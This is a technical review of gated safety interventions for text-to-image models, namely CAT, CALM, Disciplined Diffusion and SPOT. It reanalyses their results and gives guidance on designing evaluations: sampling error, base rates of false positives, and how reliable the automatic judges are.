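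#### The maps and the gates

The simplest map adds a constant, the difference between the average safe and average unsafe activation. Linear transport rescales and shifts each number in the activation separately, and an affine map multiplies the activation by a full matrix. CAT's own map adds the output of a small neural network. In a two-dimensional example, the constant shift could not turn a horizontal oval into a vertical one with the same centre, and linear transport squashed the horizontal oval into a strip. The network reproduced the vertical oval.

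The network trains on pairs of unsafe and safe activations, $z_u$ and $z_s$, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert z_s - T(z_u)\rVert_2 + \lambda\,\lVert z_s - T(z_s)\rVert_2$$

The first term trains the map to move the unsafe activation to the safe activation it is paired with. The second penalises the map for moving activations that are already safe, so the map learns some of the selectivity that a gate would otherwise provide.

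The bounding-box gate comes from earlier work on linear transport. It opens when every number in $\bar z$ lies within the range that is usual for unsafe activations. The Gaussian gate models safe and unsafe activations as two bell-shaped distributions and opens when the unsafe one is likely enough. The Mahalanobis gate measures the distance to the centre $\mu_u$ of the unsafe activations,

$$D^2 = (\bar z-\mu_u)^{\top}\,\hat\Sigma_u^{-1}\,(\bar z-\mu_u)$$

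and opens when the distance is below a cut-off, for example one that includes 95% of unsafe examples. The matrix $\hat\Sigma_u$ estimates how unsafe activations vary, so a deviation counts for less in a direction where they vary a lot. This gate takes no account of where the safe activations lie. If many of them fall inside the same region, it will open for them too.

#### Results

The researchers trained on 90% of the pairs and tested on the rest, so the test covers new prompts from the same generator and categories, not a new dataset. The attack success rates are multiples of 1/230, which is consistent with one picture for each held-out unsafe prompt. The researchers used ShieldGemma to judge the pictures. They measured damage to harmless pictures only by the CLIP score on COCO, on a scale where 0.35 corresponds to 35 in most other papers.

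The table gives attack success rate and CLIP score at the strength the paper selected for each combination. The penalised network uses $\lambda = 0.5$. Its bounding-box result on Z-Image comes from the paper's detailed results, because the summary figures are for a different penalty.

| Model and map | No gate | Bounding box | Gaussian | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Infinity**, untreated | 31.74% / 0.33 | – | – | – |
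| Constant shift | 12.17% / 0.32 | 21.30% / 0.31 | 15.65% / 0.31 | 13.48% / 0.32 |
| Linear transport | 0.00% / 0.07 | 13.48% / 0.25 | 0.00% / 0.07 | 2.61% / 0.16 |
| Affine | 5.65% / 0.10 | 23.48% / 0.30 | 3.48% / 0.10 | 14.78% / 0.25 |
| Network | 2.61% / 0.08 | 22.61% / 0.27 | 2.17% / 0.08 | 11.30% / 0.25 |
| Network, penalised | 2.17% / 0.18 | 4.78% / 0.32 | 9.13% / 0.18 | 10.00% / 0.30 |
| **Z-Image**, untreated | 33.91% / 0.35 | – | – | – |
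| Constant shift | 10.87% / 0.34 | 9.57% / 0.34 | 32.17% / 0.34 | 34.78% / 0.35 |
| Linear transport | 1.74% / 0.08 | 2.61% / 0.22 | 32.61% / 0.22 | 34.78% / 0.35 |
| Affine | 6.09% / 0.25 | 33.48% / 0.35 | 8.70% / 0.25 | 34.78% / 0.35 |
| Network | 9.13% / 0.34 | 10.00% / 0.20 | 32.61% / 0.33 | 34.78% / 0.35 |
| Network, penalised | 6.96% / 0.33 | 4.35% / 0.30 | 7.39% / 0.30 | 34.78% / 0.35 |

Infinity is an autoregressive model, which predicts image tokens instead of removing noise. Without a gate, linear transport eliminated Infinity's unsafe pictures only by destroying all its pictures. Their CLIP score was 0.07, which means that they no longer matched their captions. The Mahalanobis gate raised the score to 0.16 and the bounding-box gate raised it to 0.25, but many harmless pictures were evidently still damaged.

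The gate formulas for language models allow a rough estimate of how often these gates opened. The estimate compares gated and ungated runs at equal strength and assumes that each picture was either fully steered or left alone. By this estimate, the bounding box opened on about 58% of unsafe prompts and 32% of harmless captions, while the Mahalanobis gate opened on about 92% and 71%. The gate in CAST, which adds refusal to language models, missed about a fifth of harmful prompts but opened on at most 7% of harmless ones.

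The penalised network with a bounding box provides the strongest evidence that gating can protect harmless pictures. The same estimate is 91% for unsafe prompts and only 4% for harmless captions. However, this result depends on a single value of the penalty. With $\lambda$ at 0.25 or 0.75, the same gate left at least 21% of the pictures unsafe at every strength. Some variation is natural because steering at one layer affects what the gate receives at later layers, but such a large difference on both sides of one setting needs replication. The paper describes no separate validation set, so the researchers may have chosen the best settings from results on the test prompts.

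#### Gates that failed on Z-Image

On Z-Image, a diffusion transformer, the Mahalanobis gate appears never to have opened. The attack success rate was 34.78% for every map at every strength, and the rate within each of the six categories did not change either. If the gate had opened, steering at different strengths would have produced different pictures. The untreated model's rate was 33.91%, a difference of only two pictures out of 230.

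With three of the maps (the constant shift, linear transport and the unpenalised network), the Gaussian gate seems to have opened on harmless captions and stayed closed on unsafe prompts. The unsafe rate stayed between 32% and 35%, while the COCO score matched the ungated score at every strength. With the affine map, the bounding box shows this pattern and the Gaussian gate doesn't, so two labels may be swapped. The paper doesn't report how often each gate opened on harmless and unsafe prompts, which would have revealed a reversed gate or swapped labels.

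Chrabąszcz and colleagues present the penalised network without a gate as their best Z-Image setting, with 6.96% unsafe pictures and a CLIP score of 0.33. Two other settings in their detailed results had the same CLIP score but fewer unsafe pictures. A Gaussian gate with a penalty of 0.75 left 3.91%, and the network at full strength with neither gate nor penalty left 1.74%. The network did little damage on average to this model, so a gate had little to recover. Still, the CLIP score fell from 0.35 to 0.33, which is about 2 points on the usual scale and more than the 0.45 points that SAeUron lost on COCO.

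#### What else the experiment tested

On Z-Image, steering only the text component left 2.17% of pictures unsafe, while steering both the text and image components left 6.96%. Steering only the image component had no benefit. On Infinity, steering either component alone left at least 30% of pictures unsafe, while steering both left 4.78%. The paper's conclusion that steering both is best therefore holds only for Infinity.

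In a test on Z-Image limited to sexual content, the constant shift with a bounding box left 7.32% of the pictures unsafe, while the network left 4.68% unsafe. Their CLIP scores were 0.34 and 0.33, respectively. The percentages suggest about 41 test prompts, so the two methods differ by roughly one unsafe picture. This gives little support to the claim the test was meant to demonstrate, that linear methods fail even for a single category.

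The dataset's harmless prompts could provide a much better test of false positives, because a gate might confuse some of them with unsafe ones. One describes a woman in a bikini bottom walking towards the surf, and another describes a tourist posing in a replica pillory. The paper reports the effect of steering on the unsafe half of each held-out pair and on COCO captions, but not on the harmless half.

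Chrabąszcz and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over all positions can hide a small unsafe detail. The swastika in the tattoo example might cover only a few patches, so $\bar z$ would hardly change. A gate based on SAE features could test each patch separately, as SAeUron's suppression rule already does, and open for the whole picture when an unwanted feature is strong on enough patches. The required number of patches would have to be low, because a wound that covers five patches on SAeUron's 16 by 16 grid occupies only 2% of the picture. But a low number would also make the gate more likely to open on stray activations in harmless pictures.

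### Choosing corrections by category

Park and colleagues found that no fixed set of directions covers all unsafe language without disturbing safety-adjacent terms. Their method, CALM, therefore chooses corrections for each prompt. It reuses their 30 unsafe terms for each of I2P's seven categories and pairs each term with a harmless one of similar form or context, for example "noose" with "cord" and "corpse" with "mannequin".

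The gate, which the paper calls routing, compares the prompt's vector $x$ with the unsafe term $u_i$ and harmless term $b_i$ in each pair. It then combines the $n$ differences for a category into one score:

$$m_i = \cos(x,u_i)-\cos(x,b_i), \qquad s_c = \gamma\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{m_i/\gamma}\Big)$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, the score lies between the average and the largest difference. CALM selects up to three categories with positive scores and leaves generation unchanged if there are none.

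Zero is a low threshold for this score. Suppose a category has two pairs, and a prompt is 0.05 closer to the unsafe term in one pair and 0.05 closer to the harmless term in the other. The average difference is zero, but the score is about 0.012, so the gate opens. Many harmless prompts may therefore receive some correction. Park and colleagues do not report how often the gate stays closed on harmless prompts.

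#### The correction

For each selected category, CALM computes a direction $q_c$ of length 1 from the average difference between the unsafe and harmless terms. A token's vector $h$ counts as a violation if $q_c^{\top}h + 0.05\,\lVert h\rVert$ is positive. With one selected category, CALM changes it to

$$h' = h - \big(q_c^{\top}h + 0.05\,\lVert h\rVert\big)\,q_c$$

This is the smallest move that puts the token on the safe side of the boundary with a 5% margin. Because of the margin, a token with no component along $q_c$ also counts as a violation, but it moves by only 5% of its length. When several categories apply, CALM finds the nearest vector that satisfies all the boundaries the token violates.

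How individual terms are paired does not affect $q_c$, because the average of the differences equals the difference between the two averages. Pairing "noose" with "medicine" instead of "cord" would leave the direction unchanged. The pairing matters only for the gate, which scores each pair separately. For the correction itself, CALM uses one direction per category. Its advantage over simple removal is that the harmless terms cancel some of what the unsafe terms share with ordinary language.

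CALM also intervenes during the first 30% of the denoising steps. It compares the difference between the denoiser's predictions with and without the prompt to a direction obtained from the unsafe and harmless terms. Where the two point the same way, it subtracts three times the difference's component along that direction. With one selected category, this reverses the component unless a cap limits the correction.

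#### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4

The three attack columns give the share of prompts for which NudeNet detected nudity in the output. SGF is an addition to SAFREE that uses reference images to guide denoising.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | COCO FID | COCO CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 79.7% | 80.2% | 96.2% | 24.53 | 0.312 |
| UCE | 11.4% | 26.5% | 41.4% | 25.29 | 0.303 |
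| SAFREE | 27.8% | 28.4% | 60.3% | 26.44 | 0.308 |
| SAFREE with SGF | 7.6% | 25.9% | 58.1% | 26.85 | 0.300 |
| CALM | 7.6% | 17.6% | 18.2% | 24.68 | 0.309 |

CALM's advantage is largest on MMA-Diffusion, where SAFREE failed on more than three times as many prompts as CALM did. CALM's COCO scores are close to the unprotected model's. The gate may open on many COCO captions, so small corrections could explain this result as well as selectivity could.

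The results don't depend on one particular list of terms. The rates on the three sets were 3.8%, 9.4% and 12.2% with replacement lists written by Gemini, and 1.0%, 12.8% and 21.3% with those written by Qwen3-8B.

On a wider range of harms, CALM reduced the average unsafe rate over I2P's seven categories from 37.8% to 15.9%, as judged by Qwen3-VL. When another vision-language model was the judge, CALM did about as well as Safe Latent Diffusion with SGF. ViSU is a better test of transfer because it has 20 categories and CALM's terms cover only I2P's seven. CALM reduced the unsafe rate on ViSU from 32.0% to 11.5%, compared with 20.5% for SAFREE. Safe-CLIP, a fine-tuned text encoder, reached 9.0%, but it had been trained on ViSU's training data. Each method generated only 200 images in this test.

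CALM also reduced nudity on newer backbones when tested with Ring-A-Bell prompts. The nudity rate fell from 69.6% to 24.1% on SDXL, from 39.2% to 16.5% on SANA 1.5 and from 62.0% to 19.0% on OmniGen2. FLUX.1 was the hardest case, as it was for AEGIS. Its rate fell from 73.4% to 43.0%, and the match between prompt and picture fell from 0.311 to 0.286.

#### How much the gate contributes

An ablation, which removes one part of a method at a time, suggests that limiting the number of categories contributes little. Each figure below is an average over three samples of 30 harmful prompts.

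| Version | Attack success rate | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Full CALM, at most three categories | 6.7% | 0.268 |
| Up to all seven categories | 6.7% | 0.263 |
| Half of the term pairs | 11.1% | 0.266 |
| No correction during denoising | 10.0% | 0.274 |
| No correction of the text | 28.9% | 0.299 |
| One pooled subspace removed from every prompt | 45.6% | 0.313 |

Allowing all seven categories left the attack success rate unchanged and lowered the CLIP score by 0.005. Correcting the text matters far more. The pooled subspace did much worse, but it differs from CALM in several ways, so the gap doesn't measure the gate's value.

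This ablation used only harmful prompts, so it could not show a benefit for harmless pictures. It also appears to keep the test for positive scores and remove only the limit of three. Park and colleagues' direct evidence about harmless prompts comes from the text encoder. Subtracting harmless terms preserved harmless vectors better than removing an unsafe subspace, and applying the correction by category preserved them better still. They did not repeat that comparison with generated pictures.

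Selecting too few categories can also weaken protection. CASG steers away from only one category at a time. When Park and colleagues combined it with SAFREE, 72.2% of Ring-A-Bell prompts produced nudity, compared with 27.8% for SAFREE alone. If CASG selects the wrong category for a disguised prompt, it does not steer away from the right one.

### Blurring only flagged pictures

A gate can also control an edit to the finished picture. In *Disciplined Diffusion*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the prompt to decide whether to look for unsafe regions, and then blur those regions instead of blocking the whole picture. They do this partly for security, because an attacker whose picture is blocked learns that the filter detected the prompt and can keep changing the wording until a picture appears.

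The gate uses a small network, trained on labelled prompts, to map CLIP's vector for the prompt to a new space where harmful and harmless prompts should be further apart. The gate then retrieves the nearest stored prompts of each kind and measures how close the new prompt is to both groups. A classifier turns these two measurements into a safety score between 0 and 1. An attacker can often reword a prompt so that it no longer resembles one forbidden phrase, but making it resemble harmless prompts as a group should be harder.

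If the score is below a threshold, the system generates a provisional picture and divides its latent into patches. It adds noise to one patch at a time, decodes the result and measures how much less similar the picture becomes to the retrieved harmful prompts. If the drop in similarity exceeds a cut-off, the system treats the patch as unsafe and blurs it. The system sets the cut-off with Otsu's method, a standard way to split values into two groups.

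With this design, a false positive does less damage than a black picture would, but it still does some. Otsu's method finds a split in almost any set of values, whether or not any of them indicates harm, so nearly every harmless picture that reaches this stage will have some region blurred. In a picture of surgery, that region would probably be the operation, because it most resembles the harmful prompts.

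The test uses NudeNet to count exposed body parts in the generated images and measures the percentage reduction from the unprotected model's count. Zhang and colleagues report reductions of 96.7% on I2P's 931 sexual prompts and 99.7% on NSFW-56k, a large set of sexually explicit prompts. On two sets of prompts from SneakyPrompt, an attack that searches for wording that gets past filters, the reductions were 99.5% and 98.4%. SafeGen, which changes the denoiser's self-attention layers and applies to every prompt, reached 92.7% on I2P and between 98.0% and 99.4% on the other three sets. Stable Diffusion's safety checker reached between 71% and 75%.

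Those results imply that the gate has high coverage. Prompts it doesn't flag go through ordinary generation, so it must have flagged the prompts responsible for nearly all of the nudity. But a developer could get the same coverage by setting the threshold so high that the gate also flags most harmless prompts. A removal rate therefore helps evaluate a gate only if the false-positive rate at the same threshold is also known.

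### Rewriting only risky prompts

Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *SPOT*, apply a gate to the prompt's wording and leave the model's activations alone. They also give a simple mathematical reason for intervening selectively. Let $u$ be the expected unsafe score of the pictures for a prompt $c$, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $G^*$ is the original model and $G$ the model with a safeguard, then

$$u(G\mid c) \;\ge\; u(G^*\mid c) - \mathrm{TV}\big(G(\cdot\mid c),\,G^*(\cdot\mid c)\big)$$

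The last term is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of pictures. If 60% of the pictures for a prompt are unsafe and the target is 10%, the distance must be at least 0.5. If a prompt already meets the target, any change to its pictures is unnecessary damage, but the inequality doesn't help a developer recognise such prompts.

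SPOT uses a language model to estimate the risk $\hat u$ of a prompt and to propose safer versions. It chooses the version $c'$ with the lowest value of

$$J(c') = d(c,c') + \alpha\,\max\big(0,\;\hat u(c')-\tau\big)$$

where $d$ is the distance in meaning from the original and $\tau$ is the highest acceptable risk. The original prompt is always among the candidates. If its estimated risk is below $\tau$, it has a value of zero and no rewrite can beat it. After generation, a vision-language model scores the picture against the same threshold, and if the picture fails, SPOT tries again.

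Of the other methods in the table, POSI, IPR and VALOR also rewrite prompts, while LatentGuard is a learned detector that works on the text encoder's output. The unsafe rates are for Stable Diffusion 1.5 images, as classified by Q16 and NudeNet. The last column gives the share of 3,000 COCO captions that each rewriting method left unchanged.

| Method | CoProV2 | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | COCO FID | COCO CLIP | Captions unchanged |
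|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 51% | 36% | 52% | 32.34 | 33.42 | – |
| LatentGuard | 6% | 16% | 10% | 33.59 | 33.26 | – |
| SAFREE | 9% | 9% | 11% | 37.87 | 31.99 | – |
| POSI | 16% | 15% | 19% | 34.26 | 28.49 | 25.9% |
| IPR | 8% | 8% | 9% | 37.78 | 30.10 | 54.9% |
| VALOR | 16% | 18% | 18% | 32.61 | 33.28 | 92.4% |
| SPOT | 4% | 6% | 4% | 32.46 | 33.36 | 97.7% |

Among the four rewriting methods, the CLIP score on harmless captions rises with the share of those captions left unchanged. The methods differ in other ways, but this is fairly direct evidence that harmless images are better preserved when a method intervenes less often. SPOT has both the smallest loss in CLIP score and the lowest unsafe rates, so greater selectivity did not require weaker protection against unsafe images.

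Lee and colleagues tuned SPOT only on CoProV2, a collection of unsafe prompts in seven categories, so the other two unsafe sets test transfer. SPOT kept the rate of unsafe pictures low on both. LatentGuard did nearly as well as SPOT on CoProV2, but its rate on I2P was 16%, even though the unprotected model produced fewer unsafe pictures on I2P than on CoProV2. A detector that works well on the data used to tune a system can evidently miss many prompts from real users.

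SPOT's gate rewrote 2.3% of the COCO captions and about 92% of unsafe prompts, which gives a direct estimate of how often it triggers. Pictures from the remaining unsafe prompts still had to pass a check after generation, so SPOT depends less on a single test than CAT or CALM does. However, if no picture passes within the allowed attempts, SPOT returns the last one anyway. This happened for 3.6% of prompts, and an operator who needs stricter protection could refuse those requests instead.

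SPOT's low false-positive rate applies to everyday captions. A language model can use the context of the whole prompt, which gives it an advantage over a gate that compares vectors for single terms. Testing the language model on the OVERT benchmark would show how much of that advantage remains on harmless requests that touch on safety topics.

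## Designing an evaluation and reading its numbers

Few published tests cover everything a developer needs to know about transfer and side effects. Researchers often choose a strength or threshold using the same results they report, and many take their harmless prompts only from COCO. A developer can avoid both problems by settling the design before running the test.

### A procedure for testing transfer

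1. Split the source data into three parts. Use the first to choose features and fit the gate, the second to set the strength and threshold, and the third to measure the reduction on the source.
2. Record the layer, features, strength and threshold, and do not change them again.
3. Run the system on at least one new set of prompts from the same category, one new category of harm and one adversarial set.
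4. Run it on general harmless prompts and, separately, on safety-adjacent ones.
5. Repeat every run with no intervention, with random features and with the gate removed.
6. Repeat the runs at several strengths and plot the unsafe rate against the damage to harmless prompts.

Park and colleagues come close to following step 2, since they wrote their term lists before the evaluation and used the same settings for every prompt set. For the new category in step 3, the developer has to remove any source prompt that also carries the target's label.

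One number can then summarise transfer. If $R^0$ is the unsafe rate without the intervention and $R$ the rate with it, the share of the reduction that survives on the target is

$$\text{retention} = \frac{1 - R_t/R_t^0}{1 - R_s/R_s^0}$$

where $s$ is the source and $t$ the target. An intervention that takes the source from 40% to 10% and the target from 30% to 15% achieves reductions of 75% and 50%, so it retains two thirds of its effect.

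An adversarial test can vary the randomness as well as the wording. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) did this in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* to test their method EBSG, which steers the parts of a picture that match stored unsafe examples. For each of 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts, they made 24 pictures, adding noise during generation, and kept the one that NudeNet scored as most unsafe. Only one prompt produced clear nudity. Repeated sampling is an easy way to imitate a user who keeps retrying.

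A random feature can be a misleading control. When researchers amplified one in a language model, refusals almost disappeared, so an arbitrary change can have a large effect. Suppressing a random SAE feature, however, usually changes nothing because the feature is already inactive, which makes the chosen feature look special by comparison. A fair control uses several random features that are active on the unsafe prompts about as often and as strongly as the chosen ones.

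The developer should also plot a whole curve for the ungated version, because ungated suppression at half strength might do as well as gated suppression at full strength. They should mark the setting from step 2 on each curve, because picking the best point on the target's curve afterwards would be tuning on the target.

Missing outputs can distort all of these rates. Xue and colleagues compute final figures only after confirming that each of the 4,703 I2P prompts has exactly ten pictures, so failed runs cannot drop out of the average unnoticed.

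### Sampling error

Chrabąszcz and colleagues report that 6.96% of Z-Image's pictures were still unsafe with their penalised network, and 9.57% with a constant shift and a bounding-box gate. They held out 10% of 2,300 pairs, which implies 230 test prompts, so these rates probably correspond to 16 and 22 unsafe pictures.

The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true rate behind a count. For an observed rate $\hat p$ from $n$ prompts, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

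$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The 95% confidence interval is about 4.3% to 11.0% for 16 of 230 and about 6.4% to 14.1% for 22 of 230. These intervals overlap so much that the two methods may not differ.

When both methods ran on the same prompts, counting the prompts on which only one method failed is more informative than checking for overlap alone. Suppose 12 prompts failed only with the constant shift and 6 failed only with the network. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 24% of the time. For a split of 6 to 0, the probability would be about 3%. Papers rarely publish results for each prompt, so readers usually can't tell which case applies. If the methods ran on separate sets of prompts, each would need about 1,700 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a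 true difference of this size.

Ablations often use far fewer prompts. In Park and colleagues' ablation of CALM, each sample had 30 prompts, so one picture changes a sample's attack success rate by 3.3 percentage points. The full method's rate was 6.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points. Removing the correction during denoising raised the rate to 10.0%, an increase smaller than the standard deviation. The full method also averaged 10.0% in a separate test on another 30 prompts, so these results cannot show that the denoising correction lowers the rate. With a single pooled subspace, the rate was 45.6%, and chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

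Ten pictures for each of 230 prompts give less information than 2,300 independent observations would, because unsafe pictures cluster on certain prompts. A bootstrap that resamples prompts can account for this. The developer draws 230 prompts at random with replacement, keeps all ten pictures for each, recalculates the rate of unsafe pictures, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting rates is the 95% confidence interval.

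Xue and colleagues define a bootstrap statistic that describes the worst prompt in a small batch. They draw 25 prompts, record the highest share of unsafe pictures that any one prompt produces, and average this maximum over 10,000 draws. The statistic distinguishes poorly between safeguards once even a small share of prompts always yield unsafe pictures. If one prompt in ten does, about 93% of the draws will contain such a prompt and score 100%.

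### Who receives the interventions

A gate's error rates mean little unless you know the mix of prompts it will receive. Suppose 10,000 prompts include 100 unsafe ones, 500 safety-adjacent ones and 9,400 general ones, and the gate opens at the rates Park and colleagues measured for their linear classifier.

| Prompts | Number | Gate opens on | Interventions | Share of interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
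| Unsafe | 100 | 94.5% | 94.5 | 17% |
| Safety-adjacent | 500 | 27.0% | 135.0 | 25% |
| General harmless | 9,400 | 3.4% | 319.6 | 58% |
| Total | 10,000 | – | 549.1 | 100% |

Only about one in six of the gate's interventions is on an unsafe prompt. On a test set with equal numbers of unsafe and general prompts, more than 96% of the same gate's interventions would be on unsafe ones.

General prompts receive most of the mistaken interventions because there are so many of them. Halving their false-positive rate would cut the total from 549 to 389, while halving the rate for safety-adjacent prompts would cut it only to 482. But each safety-adjacent prompt is far more likely to receive a mistaken intervention. A single false-positive rate for all harmless prompts (4.6% in this example) hides that difference.

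The calculation is only illustrative, because the traffic is invented and the rates come from single terms and short phrases rather than full prompts. Also, an intervention on a harmless prompt does no damage if the picture still contains everything the user asked for.

### When the prompt-level and image-level rates disagree

Suppression can make unsafe pictures rarer while spreading them over more prompts. Suppose a test has ten prompts with ten pictures each. Without suppression, four prompts produce six unsafe pictures each, so the image-level rate is 24% and the prompt-level rate, the share of prompts with at least one unsafe picture, is 40%. With suppression, six prompts produce three unsafe pictures each. The image-level rate falls to 18%, but the prompt-level rate rises to 60%.

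Which system is safer depends on how many pictures a user sees. If a prompt has $u$ unsafe pictures among ten, the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes at least one is

$$1 - \binom{10-u}{k}\Big/\binom{10}{k}$$

Averaging this over all ten prompts gives the share of requests that show the user something unsafe:

| Pictures shown per request | Without suppression | With suppression |
|---|---|---|
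| 1 | 24.0% | 18.0% |
| 2 | 34.7% | 32.0% |
| 3 | 38.7% | 42.5% |
| 4 | 39.8% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 40.0% | 60.0% |

Suppression helps a service that shows one or two pictures per prompt but hurts one that shows three or more. Reports of a prompt-level rate therefore need to include the number of pictures per prompt, ideally the same number the product shows.

SAeUron showed this pattern on FLUX.1. Among prompts that produced at least one unsafe picture, the average number of unsafe pictures per prompt fell from 4.6 to 3.7 out of ten.

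Some of the rise could be measurement error. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless pictures, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one of ten pictures for 9.6% of harmless prompts. Slight distortions from suppression could add false alarms across many prompts. Human labels can help separate false alarms from real failures. For *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), a study of how unlearning depends on the initial noise, five annotators labelled 2,000 pictures per method, from 100 prompts with 20 random seeds each. Their labels supported the same conclusion as the automatic detectors.

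### How judges mislead

A nudity detector will find no nudity in a picture of coloured noise, which is why linear transport scored a perfect 0% on Infinity while destroying its pictures. To address this problem, Kil and colleagues use a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to give each picture one of four labels: safe, partial violation, full violation or not relevant. The last label covers both ruined pictures and intact ones that lack the relevant subject, such as a person in a nudity test.

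They then scored the same pictures with NudeNet. These are the results for Ring-A-Bell (RECE edits the model's weights):

| Method | Flagged by NudeNet | Full violation | Not relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 63.3% | 50.6% | 3.8% |
| RECE | 8.9% | 0.0% | 45.6% |
| SAFREE | 8.9% | 11.4% | 5.1% |
| SAFREE with SGF | 1.3% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| EBSG | 11.4% | 2.5% | 1.3% |

RECE and SAFREE get the same NudeNet score, but nearly half of RECE's images no longer show anything relevant to the prompt. This was hard to detect from harmless COCO prompts, on which RECE's CLIP score was 0.255, compared with 0.268 for the unprotected model. An evaluation therefore has to measure relevance on the unsafe prompts too.

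The choice of judge also changes the ranking. On all four nudity test sets, NudeNet flags more pictures from EBSG than from SAFREE with SGF, but the vision-language model finds fewer full violations in EBSG's pictures. Kil and colleagues acknowledge that a difference in ranking doesn't show which judge is right. They designed both EBSG and the evaluation that favours it, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

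The disagreement is even larger for self-harm. Q16 flagged 13.3% of the pictures made with Safe Latent Diffusion's strongest setting, the lowest rate of any method, but the vision-language model labelled only 5.0% of the same pictures as either safe or partial violations, which was also the lowest rate.

#### Thresholds and rubrics

Two papers can both use NudeNet to detect nudity and still measure different things. Park and colleagues found nudity for 79.7% of Ring-A-Bell prompts on unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4, while Kil and colleagues found it for 63.3%. Kil and colleagues had raised the confidence threshold to 0.8 to avoid false alarms, and the two papers also used different samplers. Konovalova and colleagues used the same threshold as Xue and colleagues, 0.6, but a different version of the detector. A usable report states the detector version, the threshold and the body parts counted,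 as Konovalova and colleagues do.

A vision-language judge's verdicts depend on its instructions in the same way. Park and colleagues also use Qwen3-VL-8B for their tests across categories, but they count weak or ambiguous evidence of harm as unsafe. Kil and colleagues count partial violations as successes. A borderline picture could therefore raise the unsafe rate in the first paper and the safety rate in the second.

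#### Agreement with people

Recent comparisons with human labels show large differences between judges. For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two annotators labelled 400 generated pictures as safe or unsafe and resolved their disagreements by discussion. Stable Diffusion's safety checker agreed with the final labels on 59.0% of the pictures, a classifier called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5% and a moderation API on 89.2%. The annotators' own agreement before discussion was good but not perfect, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.786. (Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for complete agreement.)

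Kil and colleagues compared their judge with the majority vote of human annotators on 328 pictures. The two agreed on 62.2% of the pictures when using all four labels, and on 82.6% when "safe" and "partial violation" were merged. With the merged labels, agreement was 93.0% for sexual content but only 70.0% for harassment, which often depends on context that a picture doesn't show.

The errors ran mostly in one direction. The judge caught 32 of the 34 pictures that people considered full violations, but it also gave that label to 53 others. Such a strict judge can make a good safeguard look worse than it is. If the true unsafe rate is $r$, and the judge flags a share $a$ of real violations and a share $b$ of other pictures, the measured rate is

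$$m = a\,r + b\,(1-r)$$

In this sample, $a$ is 94% and $b$ is 18%. A safeguard that cut the true rate from 50% to 5% would appear to cut it from 56% to 22%, so a 90% reduction would look like 61%. But these rates pool eight kinds of harm and don't apply to each kind separately. On UnlearnDiffAtk, the judge labelled only 1.4% of EBSG's pictures as full violations, so its false-alarm rate for nudity must be far below 18%.

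A low measured rate can also mean that the judge fails to detect the harm. Xue and colleagues measured an image-level rate of only 4.43% for unprotected FLUX.1 on prompts for harmful financial advice. They warn that low rates in such niche categories may reflect gaps in what the detectors learned. A developer should confirm that the judge flags known examples of a harm before trusting a low rate for it.

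#### Detectors used in tuning

A detector used to tune or guide a safeguard can overstate how well it works, because the safeguard may produce pictures that this detector misses. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) presents STG, which guides generation with the NudeNet detector. To check for bias, the researchers also scored the pictures with a separate classifier from Falcons.ai. The two detectors disagreed in places, but STG still suppressed more nudity than the other methods at similar levels of preservation.

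For violence, the same researchers compared scores from GPT-4o and Q16 across many models and settings and found a correlation of 0.943. This supports using either judge to rank settings, but it doesn't show that the rates are accurate. A judge that reported twice the true rate would correlate perfectly with an accurate one. Two judges can also share a bias, such as scoring ruined pictures favorably.

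The most direct check is to have people label a sample of the test pictures. The sample should include pictures from every method. It should also include pictures the judge passed as well as those it flagged, because any violations the judge missed are among the pictures it passed. The annotators should not know which method made each picture. Konovalova and colleagues did this in a small check of object removal, where two people labelled 120 pictures per concept without knowing whether the model had been steered.
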